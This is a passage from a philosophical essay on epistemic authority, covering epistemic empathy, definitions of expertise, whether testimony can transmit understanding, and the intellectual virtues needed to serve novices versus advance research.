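Epistemic empathy doesn't make a person kind either, since a good con artist also knows what his victim believes and which doubts to settle first. Malfatti's later paper adds a second virtue, epistemic care, which means regarding another person's epistemic well-being as important and acting to promote it. Such care doesn't always mean giving people what they ask for. Malfatti imagines a student who memorises isolated facts because he only wants to win the local pub's trivia night. She thinks a caring teacher would try to interest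 him in something better, or set exams that he can't pass by rote.

### Does a textbook author need it?

Jäger and Malfatti claim that a person needs epistemic empathy to have the *ability* to produce understanding in others deliberately and reliably. Their claim allows that someone without it could produce understanding by chance, as when a remark on a train might make everything fall into place for a stranger.

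Good textbooks are a test of this claim. Jäger and Malfatti accept that people can improve their systems of thought by reading books, and a good physics textbook does this for thousands of readers whom its author never meets. She can't know what each of them believes, but she may know that beginners tend to think heavy things fall faster, and put the tied stones in her first chapter for that reason. We could call this empathy with a type of reader.

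Malfatti seems willing to use "empathetic" this broadly. She asked ChatGPT 4.0, now an old version of OpenAI's chatbot, about the flamingo sighting, and it suggested that the birds had strayed from their migration route, escaped, or been released on purpose. She noted that its answers were suited to types of average user rather than to individuals, but said she would have called a human who answered this way epistemically empathetic.

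A harder case is an author who doesn't know how beginners think. She writes ten versions of every chapter, tries them on different classes, and keeps whichever version leaves pupils best able to solve new problems. Her book could reliably produce understanding, as she intended. Jäger and Malfatti might reply that the ability belongs to the testing procedure and not to her, but she chose the procedure and could use it again to write a book about chemistry. So their claim is probably a little too strong for textbooks, where trial and error can partly replace empathy. It is more convincing for conversations, because nobody who phones an ornithologist with a question will listen to ten explanations.

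### Elgin's reply

Elgin agrees with Jäger and Malfatti that empathy matters, because someone who understands a subject is of little help to you if she can't put her understanding in terms you can follow and use. Elgin proposes the name "epistemic source" for a person who has both the relevant expertise and epistemic empathy.

Elgin disagrees with Goldman's definition of expertise, which depends on how many true and false beliefs a person has. She thinks that tallying them is misguided. Experts on string theory or dark matter understand their subjects better than nearly anyone else, but they probably don't have many significant true beliefs about them, because nobody does yet.

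She also thinks that expertise is far more common than Goldman allows. New parents ask more experienced ones, often at the playground, how to soothe a teething baby or when to start solid food, so she calls this "playground expertise". On her definition, you are an expert for another person on some matter if you understand it sufficiently better than they do. An experienced mother can therefore be an expert for a new father without being one for a paediatrician.

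This is partly a dispute about words, as Elgin says. Her "expert" is close to Jäger and Malfatti's "authority", while she reserves "authority" for people with an institutional role, such as a professor who sets deadlines or a traffic officer who issues speeding tickets. Goldman's kind of definition is still useful for calling someone an expert without saying for whom. A court looking for an expert witness, for example, wants more than a person who understands the matter better than the jury does. But Elgin's point about string theory is good, and it fits the rival account of authority. If expertise is a matter of understanding, a list of true answers would not capture what experts have most of.

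### Can a balanced system be wrong?

Jäger and Malfatti acknowledge that reflective equilibrium doesn't ensure that a system of thought represents its subject correctly, or even make this probable. If equilibrium were all that mattered, the ornithologist should have told her caller that yes, the birds had escaped from a zoo. This would have removed the conflict at once and left nearly everything he believed in place.

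Elgin therefore argues that a theory gives us understanding only if it is also grounded in fact, responds properly to evidence, and supports nontrivial inferences and actions. Observations and experimental results provide part of the link to the facts, since they have some credibility of their own before anyone fits them into a theory. For example, the man had reason to trust his eyes even though what he saw didn't fit anything else he believed.

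Elgin also requires a system to be at least as reasonable as any available alternative. She applies this to the Central Park Five, teenagers whom New York courts wrongly convicted of a brutal attack on a jogger. A critic had objected that the newspapers' account of their guilt seemed coherent to many white New Yorkers. Elgin replies that believing an account coherent doesn't make it so. The confessions contradicted one another, and the teenagers could not have got from one crime scene to the other in time. White New Yorkers could also have listened to Black New Yorkers, who gave a different account. Elgin suggests a minimum standard too, because beating the alternatives isn't always enough. We wouldn't say that the oracle at Delphi gave people an understanding of the future just because rival oracles did worse.

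The convictions were an easy case for her in one respect, because the story really was incoherent. The flamingo example is harder because the man's repaired system is coherent but partly false. Flamingos had lived further north. The world's northernmost breeding colony is in a nature reserve in north-western Germany, hundreds of kilometres from Lake Constance, according to *Which exotic animals are living in Germany?* (Rehse-Knauf, 2026). In December 2015, about 50 flamingos settled on a Dutch lake for the winter (DutchNews, *Flamingo flock moves into Zeeland*, 2015). Some of these birds may descend from escaped ones, so it is debatable whether they all count as wild, but the ornithologist's picture of where flamingos can live was too simple.

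The guess that the flamingos had escaped from a zoo was also more reasonable than the story suggests. DW's *Flamingos in Bavaria* (2016) reports that when five flamingos appeared near a Bavarian lake in the winter of 2016, experts thought they had probably escaped from a zoo. OVB online's *Ein ganz besonderer Exot am Chiemsee* (2021) traces a Chilean flamingo on another Bavarian lake to a private animal park in Salzburg, so the lack of a nearby zoo is only weak evidence against an escape. The article adds that Chilean flamingos breed in places where the temperature can fall below minus ten degrees Celsius even in summer. If other flamingos are nearly as hardy, the cold was never a good reason to think they couldn't survive at Lake Constance, and milder winters explain less about their presence there than they seemed to.

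None of this shows that the flock in the story came from a zoo. But the man can't detect the ornithologist's mistake by checking whether his beliefs fit together, because they do. If he would change his mind after reading about the Dutch flock, his system of beliefs is still responsive to evidence, and he probably has a partial understanding with an error in it. If he explained away every such report, he would fail Elgin's test however well his beliefs fitted together. Elgin concedes that her theory explains what makes an account acceptable but doesn't provide an easy way to check whether a particular account is. In practice the man depends on the ornithologist for that check too, so she needs to be right about flamingos as well as about him.

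### What authorities learn from novices

Someone who knows less might also correct the authority. Preemption is the rule that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons. Wright (2016) argues in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* that this rule makes people closed-minded towards themselves and suits intellectual vice better than virtue. She still defends a version of it for certain cases, as *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* notes.

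Wright also applies the rule to the authority herself. If my belief replaces your reasons because I am an authority, it seems I should also let it replace other people's reasons. I could keep my belief and ignore whatever anyone else said. Wright thinks an authority who lived by this rule would become closed-minded and lose her curiosity.

Jäger objects that preemption doesn't imply this. Zagzebski's rule gives preemptive force only to the beliefs of authorities, so at most an authority would have to disregard the reasons of people less advanced than she is. She could still learn from her peers and from anyone who knows more.

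Jäger then restates Wright's argument to meet his own objection. In some subjects, authorities can learn even from people who know much less, because a naive question can expose a gap in the authority's thinking or a reason she has overlooked. Jäger thinks this happens in philosophy, politics and religion. He doesn't think a cosmologist needs to listen to laypeople's fantasies about life in outer space, or that a virologist has to reconcile her views with how laypeople feel about pandemics. He and Malfatti add that novices can't help authorities as systematically or reliably as authorities can help them.

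The division by subject seems too neat. A virologist may not learn much from laypeople's feelings about pandemics, but might learn from a patient who reports an unexpected symptom. Jäger also tells a story about flying, which has little to do with values. As a trainee pilot, the philosopher Joseph Bocheński calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor climbed into his plane without answering. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor wasn't aware of. If so, the instructor could have learned something by asking for them.

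Ornithologists depend on people who phone in about strange birds. Suppose a caller at Lake Constance mentions that he once saw about 50 flamingos wintering in the Netherlands. If the ornithologist disregards this because he is a novice, she will go on telling callers that flamingos have never lived so far north. Jäger reports that Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann respond to such cases by saying that a question falls outside an authority's domain when a layperson has a method at least as good as hers, such as simply looking. Jäger finds this odd, because an astronomer who correctly predicted that a comet would be visible would lose her authority on the matter over everyone who looked up and saw it. On either view, the ornithologist should ask her caller what he saw in the Netherlands.

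## Can understanding be gained by taking someone's word?

When the ornithologist told her caller that winters at Lake Constance had become milder, he took her word for it because he had good reason to think she knew. Most philosophers would agree that he could come to know about the winters this way. They disagree about whether he could also get his understanding of the flamingos from her, or whether she only gave him information and he had to reach the understanding himself.

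The second answer, that nobody can gain understanding by taking another person's word, would help defenders of the belief-transfer account. They could say that authorities supply true beliefs, which people later use to reach understanding on their own.

### The case for saying no

Many philosophers hold that testimony can at best lay the groundwork for understanding. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, calls this view Indirectness and quotes several people who hold it. Zagzebski wrote in 2008 that understanding "cannot be given to another person at all", except that a good teacher can recreate the conditions that produce it and hope that the student will understand too. Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, wrote in 2009 that testimony can justify a belief but isn't usually a good way to acquire understanding. According to Croce, Emma Gordon also denies that people can simply give each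 other understanding the way they can give each other knowledge.

Pritchard doesn't argue for Indirectness explicitly, but one of his examples makes it attractive. A family's house burns down because of faulty wiring. The young son asks his father why, and his father tells him. The boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire. He can now name the cause, and perhaps he knows that it was the cause, but it is hard to believe he understands why the house burned down.

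The boy doesn't grasp the connection between the wiring and the fire. Many philosophers think of grasping as an ability. Hills expects someone who understands an event to be able to explain it in her own words. Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, uses a comparison with swimming to show why this view is a problem for testimony as a source of understanding. You won't learn to swim by sitting beside the pool and listening to a lesson on backstroke, even if you trust the teacher completely. If understanding requires grasping, and grasping is the exercise of an ability that nobody can pass on in words, then nobody can pass on understanding in words.

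Knowledge seems to differ from understanding in that people can gain it by taking someone's word. In Lackey's example, a tourist called Jenny arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees how to get to the Sears Tower. If the passer-by knows the way and tells her, Jenny knows it too, although she did little to find it out herself.

On the other side, Greco asks why testimony can't transmit understanding if understanding is a kind of knowledge and testimony transmits knowledge. By testimony he means the extended teaching of a classroom as well as single remarks. Boyd considers much the same argument and finds it inconclusive, because testimony may not transmit every kind of knowledge. Some philosophers deny that it transmits moral knowledge, for example. So we have to find out whether anything about understanding in particular prevents testimony from transmitting it.

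### Easy and difficult understanding

Boyd thinks understanding can be gained by taking someone's word, at least in many cases. In his main example, you are watching a baseball game with a friend who knows the sport well. The fielding team needs one more out to end the inning, and an opponent is on third base. The pitcher deliberately throws four balls too wide to hit, which lets the batter walk to first base. You ask why he would help the other team. Your friend explains that this batter is extremely good and the next one is rather poor, so it is safer to pitch to the next one.

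Boyd divides understanding into information and grasping. Here the information includes the facts about the two batters and the state of the game, and grasping is seeing how these facts make the walk a sensible choice. He argues that testimony can supply the information whether you are trying to understand why something happened, how to do something, or a whole subject. That leaves grasping as the only serious obstacle to gaining understanding from testimony.

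He agrees that your friend can't do the grasping for you. But nobody can form a belief for you either. To learn anything from what another person says, you need the right concepts, and you have to work out what she means and be at least a little alert to signs that she is unreliable. We still say that you got the knowledge from her. So a defender of Indirectness has to show that understanding requires much more of the hearer than knowledge does, not just that it requires something.

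People can sometimes understand something just by making sense of what they are told. For example, most people understand how to play the early video game Pong once they hear that you move a paddle to hit a square. Boyd calls this easy understanding. Similarly, if a colleague tells you that she left home early because there were roadworks and she wanted to beat the traffic, you understand why she left early.

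Other things are easy only for people with the right background. Boyd imagines an experienced boxer who has always fought right-handed opponents. Someone tells her that beating a left-hander is the same, except that she has to counter the left hand instead of the right. She may understand at once how to do it, because she can fit this into a network of connections she already grasps. A beginner who hears the same advice would probably have to spar with a left-hander to understand it. Boyd concedes that when a matter is difficult for someone, as quantum mechanics is for nearly everybody, testimony may only lay the groundwork for understanding.

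An electrician who was told that the cause was faulty wiring would probably understand straight away why the house burned down. The boy doesn't understand, but that is because he knows too little about electricity, not because of a general limit on what words can convey.

Pritchard might object that easy understanding isn't really understanding, because he thinks understanding is a "strong" achievement, one that requires overcoming a significant obstacle or exercising a significant level of ability. Boyd replies with Pritchard's own example of the golfer Tiger Woods, who sinks long putts with ease. Pritchard counts these putts as strong achievements because of Woods's skill, and Boyd thinks we should say the same about the boxer. This reply doesn't help with Pong, because following the explanation takes little skill. Boyd says that if Pong doesn't count as understanding, his argument doesn't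 depend on it.

But the boxer example is less useful than it seems, because her trainer needed only a sentence to give her the last piece of information, and she had spent years acquiring the skills to use it. A defender of Indirectness could say that testimony gave her one fact and that she supplied the grasp herself. Boyd has shown that understanding passes easily to people who already have most of the knowledge and skills they need. The people who rely most on authorities are often beginners, and for them Indirectness may still be roughly right. Malfatti finds Boyd's argument very convincing for the cases he describes, but says that in other cases testimony usually gives people knowledge easily but understanding only with difficulty.

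### Is understanding an ability at all?

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, challenges the premise that Boyd was prepared to grant. He uses "pessimists" for people who deny that testimony transmits understanding and "optimists" for their opponents, and he sides with the optimists. He accepts that someone who understands climate change can predict roughly what would happen if people burned less coal. But he thinks this ability is a consequence of her understanding, not a part of it.

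If so, pessimists can't argue that testimony fails to transmit understanding merely because it fails to transmit abilities. Knowledge gives people abilities too. A receptionist can tell you over the phone where the light switch is in your dark hotel room, and once you know, you can find it.

Hazlett also doubts that practice is the only way to acquire an ability. The chef Jacques Pépin tests how well meat is cooked by comparing its firmness with that of the muscle below the thumb. When the thumb touches the index finger, the muscle feels like rare meat. Adding the middle finger makes it feel medium rare, adding the ring finger medium, and adding the little finger well done. Hazlett says that anyone who has read this can test a steak correctly the first time. This is a good counterexample, but it works because readers already know how to press things and compare how firm they are. In that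 respect they resemble Boyd's boxer.

A pessimist can answer that a boy who can't do anything with the information about the wiring hasn't understood the fire, whether the abilities are part of understanding or only follow from it. Hazlett's point removes one argument for pessimism, but it doesn't show that telling the boy about the wiring is enough for him to understand the fire.

Two other arguments for pessimism seem weaker. The first is that understanding often comes with a feeling of everything falling into place, which testimony can't transmit. Hazlett replies with the example of a driver who can't work out why her old car is lurching until she realises that the parking brake is on. She has the feeling because she has understood, and people understand many simple things without it. The second argument goes back to Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates says that a jury relying on hearsay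 about something only an eyewitness could know may judge correctly but will lack *epistēmē*, which many translators render as "understanding". But people understand why historical events happened without having been there, so understanding can't always require first-hand acquaintance.

Malfatti's account of understanding doesn't rely on abilities. She thinks you understand an event when information about it fits into the web of things you already believe. The information can fail to fit because nothing in the web would have led you to expect it, because it contradicts something there, or because it has no connection with the rest. The man at Lake Constance faced a contradiction. The boy's information about the wiring has no useful connection with anything else he believes, so he can't use it to work out anything else.

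On this account, the same sentence can give two people the same knowledge but not the same understanding. The boy may come to know that the wiring caused the fire just by believing his father, who knows it did. But whether he understands the fire depends on the rest of his web, which his father didn't supply by answering one question.

### What do you take on trust when you hear an explanation?

Hazlett thinks pessimists picture testimony too simply, as a speaker asserting something and a hearer believing it. People also explain things to one another, often with comparisons, questions and objections. He mentions the film director Alfred Hitchcock, who explained suspense by contrasting a bomb under a table that explodes, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't explode.

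To decide whether explaining can count as testimony, Hazlett looks for features that distinguish testimony from other ways of learning from people. He suggests three: you hold a view based on someone's testimony only as long as you consider her credible, you are entitled to refer anyone who challenges the view to her, and you are entitled to blame her if it is wrong. Suppose a man you take for a distinguished history professor tells you that Ulysses Grant was drunk at West Point. You will drop the belief when you discover that he is a notoriously foolish graduate student. If he had persuaded you with an argument, you could go on finding it convincing whatever you learned about him.

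Hazlett believes that understanding sometimes has all of these features. We can test this on the baseball example. If you found out that your friend knew nothing about baseball and had made her explanation up, you would stop believing that the next batter is poor, and you would no longer be sure why the pitcher walked the good one. But you would still see that *if* the next batter were poor, it would make sense to walk the good one. You don't need your friend's word for that, and if someone doubted it, you wouldn't send them to her for an explanation.

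So Hazlett's features apply to only some of what you got from the explanation. You took the facts on trust, and also the claim that these facts were the pitcher's real reason. But you saw the connection between them for yourself once she had pointed it out. In harder subjects, people often take the connections on trust too. A reader might believe a historian who says that a bad harvest led to a revolution, but have only a hazy idea of how. The reader's view then has all the features of testimony, which makes it less clear how much she understands.

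### Passing on understanding and producing it

So far the speaker has understood the matter herself, but Jäger and Malfatti point out that this isn't always so. They distinguish *transmitting* understanding from *generating* it. An authority transmits understanding when she gives someone part of her own system of thought. She generates it when what she says improves the other person's understanding but doesn't match her own view. Greco says of knowledge that "one cannot transmit what one does not have", and Jäger and Malfatti apply this to understanding.

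Their simplest example is inspired by Elgin's child who thinks humans descended from apes. A young child tells you that people come from hairy creatures that could climb and play in trees, and shows you pictures of chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans in an animal atlas. You ask whether the child means the great apes, the child says yes, and you leave it there. The child has learned the name of an important category and understands the topic slightly better. But you haven't passed on your own view, because you don't believe that humans evolved from great apes.

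Jäger and Malfatti contrast this with a professor of evolutionary theory who explains to her 14-year-old how humans and the other apes evolved from a common ancestor. She anticipates what will puzzle the teenager, and she separates the claims that deserve firm belief from those that deserve only tentative acceptance. They call this transmission because she passes on central parts of her own understanding, but they add that the teenager still has some work to do.

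In earlier work, Malfatti describes a teacher who understands the theory that human activity is changing the climate but believes it is false. In class she presents it as true, and her students believe her. Malfatti says that the teacher transmits her understanding of the *theory*. She doesn't understand what is happening to the *climate*, because she rejects the correct account of it. Her students accept that account and come to understand the climate, so she has generated an understanding that she lacks.

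The example suggests that the students' understanding depends more on what the teacher says than on what she believes. Lackey has made a similar argument about knowledge. But the arrangement is fragile, because if a student asks how the theory can be true after such a cold winter, the teacher has to give an answer she finds unconvincing. She may give it well, as a good barrister would, but the students are relying on her to keep defending a theory she doesn't believe.

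### Should you ever defer to someone's understanding?

Croce makes a bolder claim than Boyd. He thinks it is sometimes rational to let an authority's understanding replace your own, much as Zagzebski thinks you should let an authority's belief replace your reasons.

He begins with a justification thesis modelled on one of Zagzebski's. Another person's understanding of a subject has authority for you if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to understand it better by believing what she believes than by trying to work out for yourself what to believe. By "better" he means more broadly, more deeply, or with a better sense of what is significant.

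Croce then weakens the preemption thesis, claiming only that in some circumstances an authority's belief replaces your own reasons, and in some her understanding replaces yours. He names two such circumstances, one where you disagree with her, and one where you agree with her and are entitled to suppose that she already has all of your reasons.

The philosopher Arnon Keren has questioned whether disagreement calls for preemption even in the case of belief, since you could suspend judgement instead. In the earlier example, the authority is right 90% of the time and the layperson 70%. If he always follows her on 100 questions, he has 90 true beliefs and 10 false ones. If he suspends judgement whenever they disagree, he has 63 true beliefs and 3 false ones. Suspending judgement does lower his chance of error, as Keren says, but he also misses many truths, as Croce says. Following her is better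 in this example unless a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true belief is good. Zagzebski adds that an authority can also advise people to suspend judgement, in which case they should follow that advice.

Croce applies the weakened thesis to understanding in several cases. One is the child who thinks that fish come up to breathe once a day, at night. His grandmother has a different account of how fish breathe, and hers is better in every respect. Her explanation only has to fit better with other things that are true, such as that fish have gills, so she doesn't need to know much zoology. Croce thinks the child should replace his account with hers.

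In another case, a student and his history professor agree that George W. Bush sent troops to Iraq to depose Saddam Hussein, but the professor says that Bush also did it because Iraq had many oil wells. Her understanding includes all of the student's and goes further, so Croce thinks it is rational for the student to set his own aside and adopt hers. This example is less convincing. The student seems to keep his old explanation and add oil to it, which preemption rules out. Historians also disagree about how much oil mattered. And if the student only adds "oil" to a list of causes, he gains information but hardly any understanding. He needs to see how control of the oil could have seemed worth a war.

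In the third case, Croce thinks preemption would be a mistake. A philosophy student has thoroughly studied one dispute about testimony. Reductionists think our justification for believing what people tell us comes from other sources, such as perception and memory, and non-reductionists deny this. The student's professor knows about newer hybrid theories that try to get beyond the dispute, so her understanding is broader. But the student understands the original dispute more deeply and has a better sense of what matters in it. If he let her understanding replace his, he would learn about the hybrid theories without connecting them to his detailed understanding of the dispute.

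Croce therefore holds that preempting is rational when the authority's understanding is better than yours in at least one respect and worse in none. He still thinks the professor may be an authority for the student under the justification thesis. This differs significantly from Zagzebski's view, which uses the preemption thesis to say what it means to treat someone as an authority.

The last case is the grandmother who only asked the child questions about why boats float. Croce says preemption was impossible here because the grandmother never told him anything he could adopt on her word.

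### Has any understanding been preempted?

The obvious objection to Croce is that nobody can adopt another person's understanding *because* she has it, since each person has to see the connections for themselves. Croce accepts this about the grasping component, but replies that preemption applies to the informational component. The child accepts what his grandmother says about fish because she says it. Her words then make the connections easy for him to see, if she has judged correctly what he can follow.

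This reply seems to leave little of the claim. If the child takes only information on trust, then his grandmother's word has replaced his earlier *beliefs* about fish and his reasons for them, which the weakened thesis about belief already allows. Even under the justification thesis for understanding, people should believe what the authority believes. Croce can still say that the learner accepts a whole package of beliefs, including beliefs about what explains what, in the hope of understanding. Including this would improve Zagzebski's account, but it would then be an account of deferring to beliefs for the sake of understanding, not of deferring to understanding.

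A further difficulty is that grasping an explanation tends to bring the learner's own reasons back in. Suppose the child's grandmother tells him that fish get oxygen from the water through their gills. He remembers that his goldfish hardly ever comes to the surface, and he sees that her explanation would lead him to expect this. He now has some reason of his own to believe her. If he were strictly preempting, he would not let it count. But noticing connections like this is a large part of understanding how fish breathe, so the better he understands it, the less his belief is likely to depend on her word alone.

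Croce could rightly answer that seeing how an explanation works is different from having evidence that it is true. The teacher who rejects climate science, for example, sees how the theory works but doesn't believe it. So the child could in principle grasp the explanation while believing it purely on his grandmother's word, but it is hard to see what he would gain by refusing to count the goldfish as evidence.

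Croce's rule is also hard to apply. You can sometimes check how often a person has been right, but it is harder to check how deeply she understands something or how well she judges what matters. A novice who can't tell which facts are important often can't tell whether someone else can. The philosophy student at least knows how hard he has worked on the dispute, but even he might overestimate what he learned from it.

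### Trusting first and grasping later

We may be able to satisfy both sides by letting trust and understanding come at different times. Suppose the boy who asked about boats is now older, and a teacher tells him that a boat floats by pushing aside its own weight in water. He believes it because she says so. That evening he presses an empty bowl into a sink full of water and feels the water push back. He adds spoons and watches the bowl settle lower. Now he can see why a loaded ship sits deeper than an empty one, and he would probably still believe what his teacher said even if he stopped trusting her.

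Preemption is a reasonable description of what the boy does in class but a poor one of what he does at the sink. Zagzebski can accept this because she lets people keep their own reasons in mind. Defenders of Indirectness can accept it too, because they would say that the teacher gave him a belief and that he got the understanding at home. An optimist would reply that he would never have looked for the right thing in the sink without the teacher.

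However, a learner doesn't always have to believe the authority first. He can explore an explanation without accepting it, as the philosophy student might do with the hybrid theories. In subjects where authorities disagree, this will often be wiser than believing whichever professor he happens to have. Trust may also take away the learner's motive for the second step. A boy who already has the right answer and needs it only for a test may never fill the sink. Finding out how often this happens would require studying how people behave.

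### How much turns on the word "transmit"?

Hazlett warns that we could define "testimony" or "transmission" so that explaining something to a person never counts. That would make pessimism true but uninteresting. Some of the dispute seems to be about words. Zagzebski's good teacher recreates the conditions that produce understanding, so her students come to share hers. Whether she has transmitted it depends on whether "transmit" requires the students to hold it on her word.

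Two claims about Socratic authorities also sound opposed but could both be true of the same conversation. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, argue that speakers can transmit understanding, though under significantly different conditions from those for transmitting knowledge. They think that a speaker who wants to transmit understanding to someone who understands less must act as a Socratic authority. Croce says that when the grandmother questions the child about boats, she gives him no testimony to adopt. She can get part of what she understands across to him without his taking her word for any of it.

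The contrast between knowing and understanding depends partly on how we describe a case. Hazlett notes that someone with no idea how wiring starts fires could naturally say, "I know the wiring was the cause, but I don't really know why the house burned down." This person lacks an explanation however we describe the case, and we shouldn't conclude much from whether we call what they lack knowledge or understanding. In *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, Croce (2020) similarly advises philosophers to stop defending their favourite views of moral understanding by arguing about whether people can transmit it.

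Other questions in the dispute don't depend on definitions. They include how much a hearer must already know before an explanation will work, whether she should set her own reasons aside while she listens, and how much responsibility a speaker has when people fail to understand her. Jäger and Malfatti think authorities have a considerable share of that responsibility. Malfatti argues that even if testimony only *causes* understanding, and understanding never rests on it as knowledge does, we would still want to know when it causes understanding.

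Pessimists and optimists should be able to agree about the boy whose house burned down. He learned the cause when he was told "faulty wiring", but that didn't help him understand it. If his father adds that a damaged wire can get hot enough to set wood alight, the boy will probably understand a little, and he will have taken his father's word about the heat. The father has supplied one more true belief, as a defender of the belief-transfer account could point out, but he chose it from the hundreds of true things he could have said about electricity because he could see what his son was missing.

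## Does serving novices take different abilities from serving research?

The father was not an electrician, but he could see what his son was missing, and a brilliant electrical engineer might not have seen it. Croce builds a theory of authority on this difference, arguing that a person needs one set of intellectual virtues to advance a field and another to help people who know less about it.

Research-oriented abilities let someone use what she knows to find and tackle new problems in her field. Croce's examples include curiosity, creativity, open-mindedness, courage and autonomy. (His 2018 paper calls these abilities "expert-oriented", but he later renamed them.) Novice-oriented abilities let her respond properly to someone who depends on her. According to Croce, the easiest to display is sensitivity to what the person needs. Others are generosity, empathy, and sensitivity to the person's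 resources, meaning what he already knows and can follow. The hardest is maieutic ability, Socrates's skill in asking questions that lead people to work things out for themselves.

### Experts and two kinds of authority

Croce uses these abilities to tell experts from authorities. An expert must have research-oriented abilities, and an authority must have novice-oriented ones. His full definitions are as follows, where "you" are the person who relies on the authority:

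| | Standing in the domain | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Has more accurate information than most people | Has research-oriented abilities |
| Authority of belief | Is more conscientious than you, and you consider her an authority | Has and uses sensitivity to your needs |
| Authority of understanding | Is more conscientious than you, and you consider her an authority | Has novice-oriented abilities and uses them extensively |

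"Conscientious" here has Zagzebski's meaning, roughly "careful in seeking the truth". Croce doesn't expect the definitions to sort everyone neatly, because people have virtues to different degrees. The more willing someone is to help you settle a question for yourself, the closer she is to being an authority of understanding.

By this definition, Professor Ivory Tower, the reclusive physicist, is an expert but not an authority, because she can't be sensitive to the needs of people she never deals with. The primary-school teacher is an authority without being an expert mathematician. Suppose a pupil adds a half and a third and gets two fifths. The teacher sees that he has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, so she asks him whether two fifths is more or less than a half. He realises that he added something to a half and ended up with less. To help him this way, she needs to know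 about fractions and how children think about them, but she doesn't need to be able to prove a new theorem.

Croce's example of an authority who isn't an expert is a student who has taken one undergraduate course on northern European literature. She can tell a friend who knows nothing about Baltic writers which ones matter most, but she couldn't discover anything new about them. Many people are both experts and authorities, such as a professor who does original research and teaches well.

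Two details of the definitions seem wrong. Under them, an authority of understanding doesn't have to understand the subject better than you do, so a scrupulous and attentive teacher who had learned everything from a bad textbook could qualify. They also require you to consider her an authority, though Croce himself allows that Socratic questioning doesn't depend on this. A simpler definition in his later paper, *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority* (Croce 2018), mostly avoids these problems. It requires only that an authority be better placed than you in the domain, for instance by understanding it better, and be sensitive to your needs.

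### When to tell and when to guide

Croce's ideal authority has accurate information, both sets of abilities, and wisdom. By wisdom he means recognising when to answer someone's question and when to guide him towards the answer. The grandmother in his examples has this wisdom, since she asks her grandson questions about boats but explains how fish breathe. Croce thinks she is a better authority than someone who, like Socrates, never gives the answer, because people sometimes gain more from being told.

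The 2018 paper doesn't explain how she should decide, but the one on epistemic paternalism helps. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting him, for the sake of his knowledge or understanding. A judge does this if she keeps a defendant's criminal record from the jurors so that it won't bias them. Goldman argued in 1991 that we can justify such interference only if we have grounds to think the person interfering is an expert.

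Croce replies with the story of Professor Everyt Solved, a leading mathematician who is insensitive to what other people need. Her student Joseph is working on the third of the problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. He knows that someone has solved it, but he wants to find the solution himself to understand the problem deeply. Everyt stops at his desk and tells him the solution before he can say a word. She has given him a true belief, but she never considered what he would lose. If she had left him alone, he might have come to understand the problem, and if he had got stuck, he could have looked the solution up.

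In another of Croce's examples, two equally experienced recruiters are choosing among 200 applicants, and one of them has developed a bias against women. His colleague gives him the CVs with the applicants' identities hidden. She knows no more about recruitment than he does, but she has noticed his bias. Croce thinks her interference is justified, but that it would not be if the man were so suspicious of his colleagues that it would make him stop trusting her. So an authority sometimes has to consider more than what someone will learn.

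These cases suggest that, as a rough rule, it is better to guide someone if he would gain from doing the work and can fall back on the answer if he fails, as Joseph could. Telling him the answer is better if a mistake would be dangerous or if he has no means of working it out. For example, a doctor whose patient is about to take twice the safe dose should warn him before asking what he thinks the liver does.

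Often the authority can avoid being paternalistic by asking the person whether he would like the answer or a hint. This would have worked with Joseph, but it doesn't always work, since a learner may not know what he would gain from a hint, and the biased recruiter might have denied that he needed any help.

### Are experts there to help laypeople?

Croce thinks that research is what makes someone an expert. In *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* (2019), Croce argues that the function of experts is to advance their field by answering questions that are still in dispute. David Coady instead thinks that experts are people laypeople can go to for accurate answers. Goldman took a similar view in 2018, when he defined an expert as someone with the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks that they couldn't manage on their own.

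Croce accepts Goldman's idea that a definition of experts should reflect what they do for a community. Anyone who takes this approach has to say what function experts have and what qualities a person needs to fulfil it. Everyone with those qualities, and no one else, should be able to fulfil the function. The definition also shouldn't include people we would never call experts.

Croce first asks what qualities an expert needs. Having fewer false beliefs than most people isn't enough. A herbalist who refuses to form an opinion about an experimental cancer drug has no false beliefs about it, while the oncologists testing it may well have some.

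Having more true beliefs than most people doesn't make someone an expert either. Denny, a ski instructor with a remarkable memory, memorizes the answers to 10,000 physiology questions to help his brother cheat in an exam. He has far more true beliefs about physiology than most people but no idea how they fit together. Croce concludes that experts must *understand* their domain better than most people do. Denny may still be an authority of belief for his brother, who only needed the answers.

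Croce then gives several counterexamples to the view that experts are there to help laypeople. Some people understand a subject very well but are bad at helping others with it, because their answers are much too complicated or they can't see what anyone could find unclear. Other people can help without being experts. A grandmother called Loren has only a vague idea of how fish breathe, but that is enough to help her grandson. Croce's friend Yaos can teach him what she has just learned in a beginners' Portuguese course. Shyler is a chemist who makes discoveries but works alone and has no social skills. Croce thinks she is obviously an expert, even though she can't explain anything to a layperson.

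The bad explainers are the weakest counterexample, because Goldman could add novice-oriented abilities to the qualities an expert needs. Croce has to make the same kind of addition to his own account, adding research-oriented abilities because he admits that someone can understand a field very well without being able to advance it. Even then, he claims only that an expert needs these qualities, not that they are sufficient, so his account doesn't fully meet the standard he set. Loren and Yaos are slightly better counterexamples, but Goldman's definition refers to helping with a *variety* of problems, and someone who has just started Portuguese will soon run out of answers.

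Shyler is the strongest counterexample to Goldman's view. A defender could say that she does help laypeople, because her discoveries will eventually reach them through others. Croce seems right to reply that if this counts as helping, it is no longer clear what capacity Shyler shares with Loren.

However, Croce's account has trouble with people who know a field thoroughly but don't advance it. He discusses an outstanding scholar who keeps her memory after a car accident but can no longer do research or take in new information. On his account she is no longer an expert, but a week after the accident she could presumably still tell a court what the evidence in her field shows.

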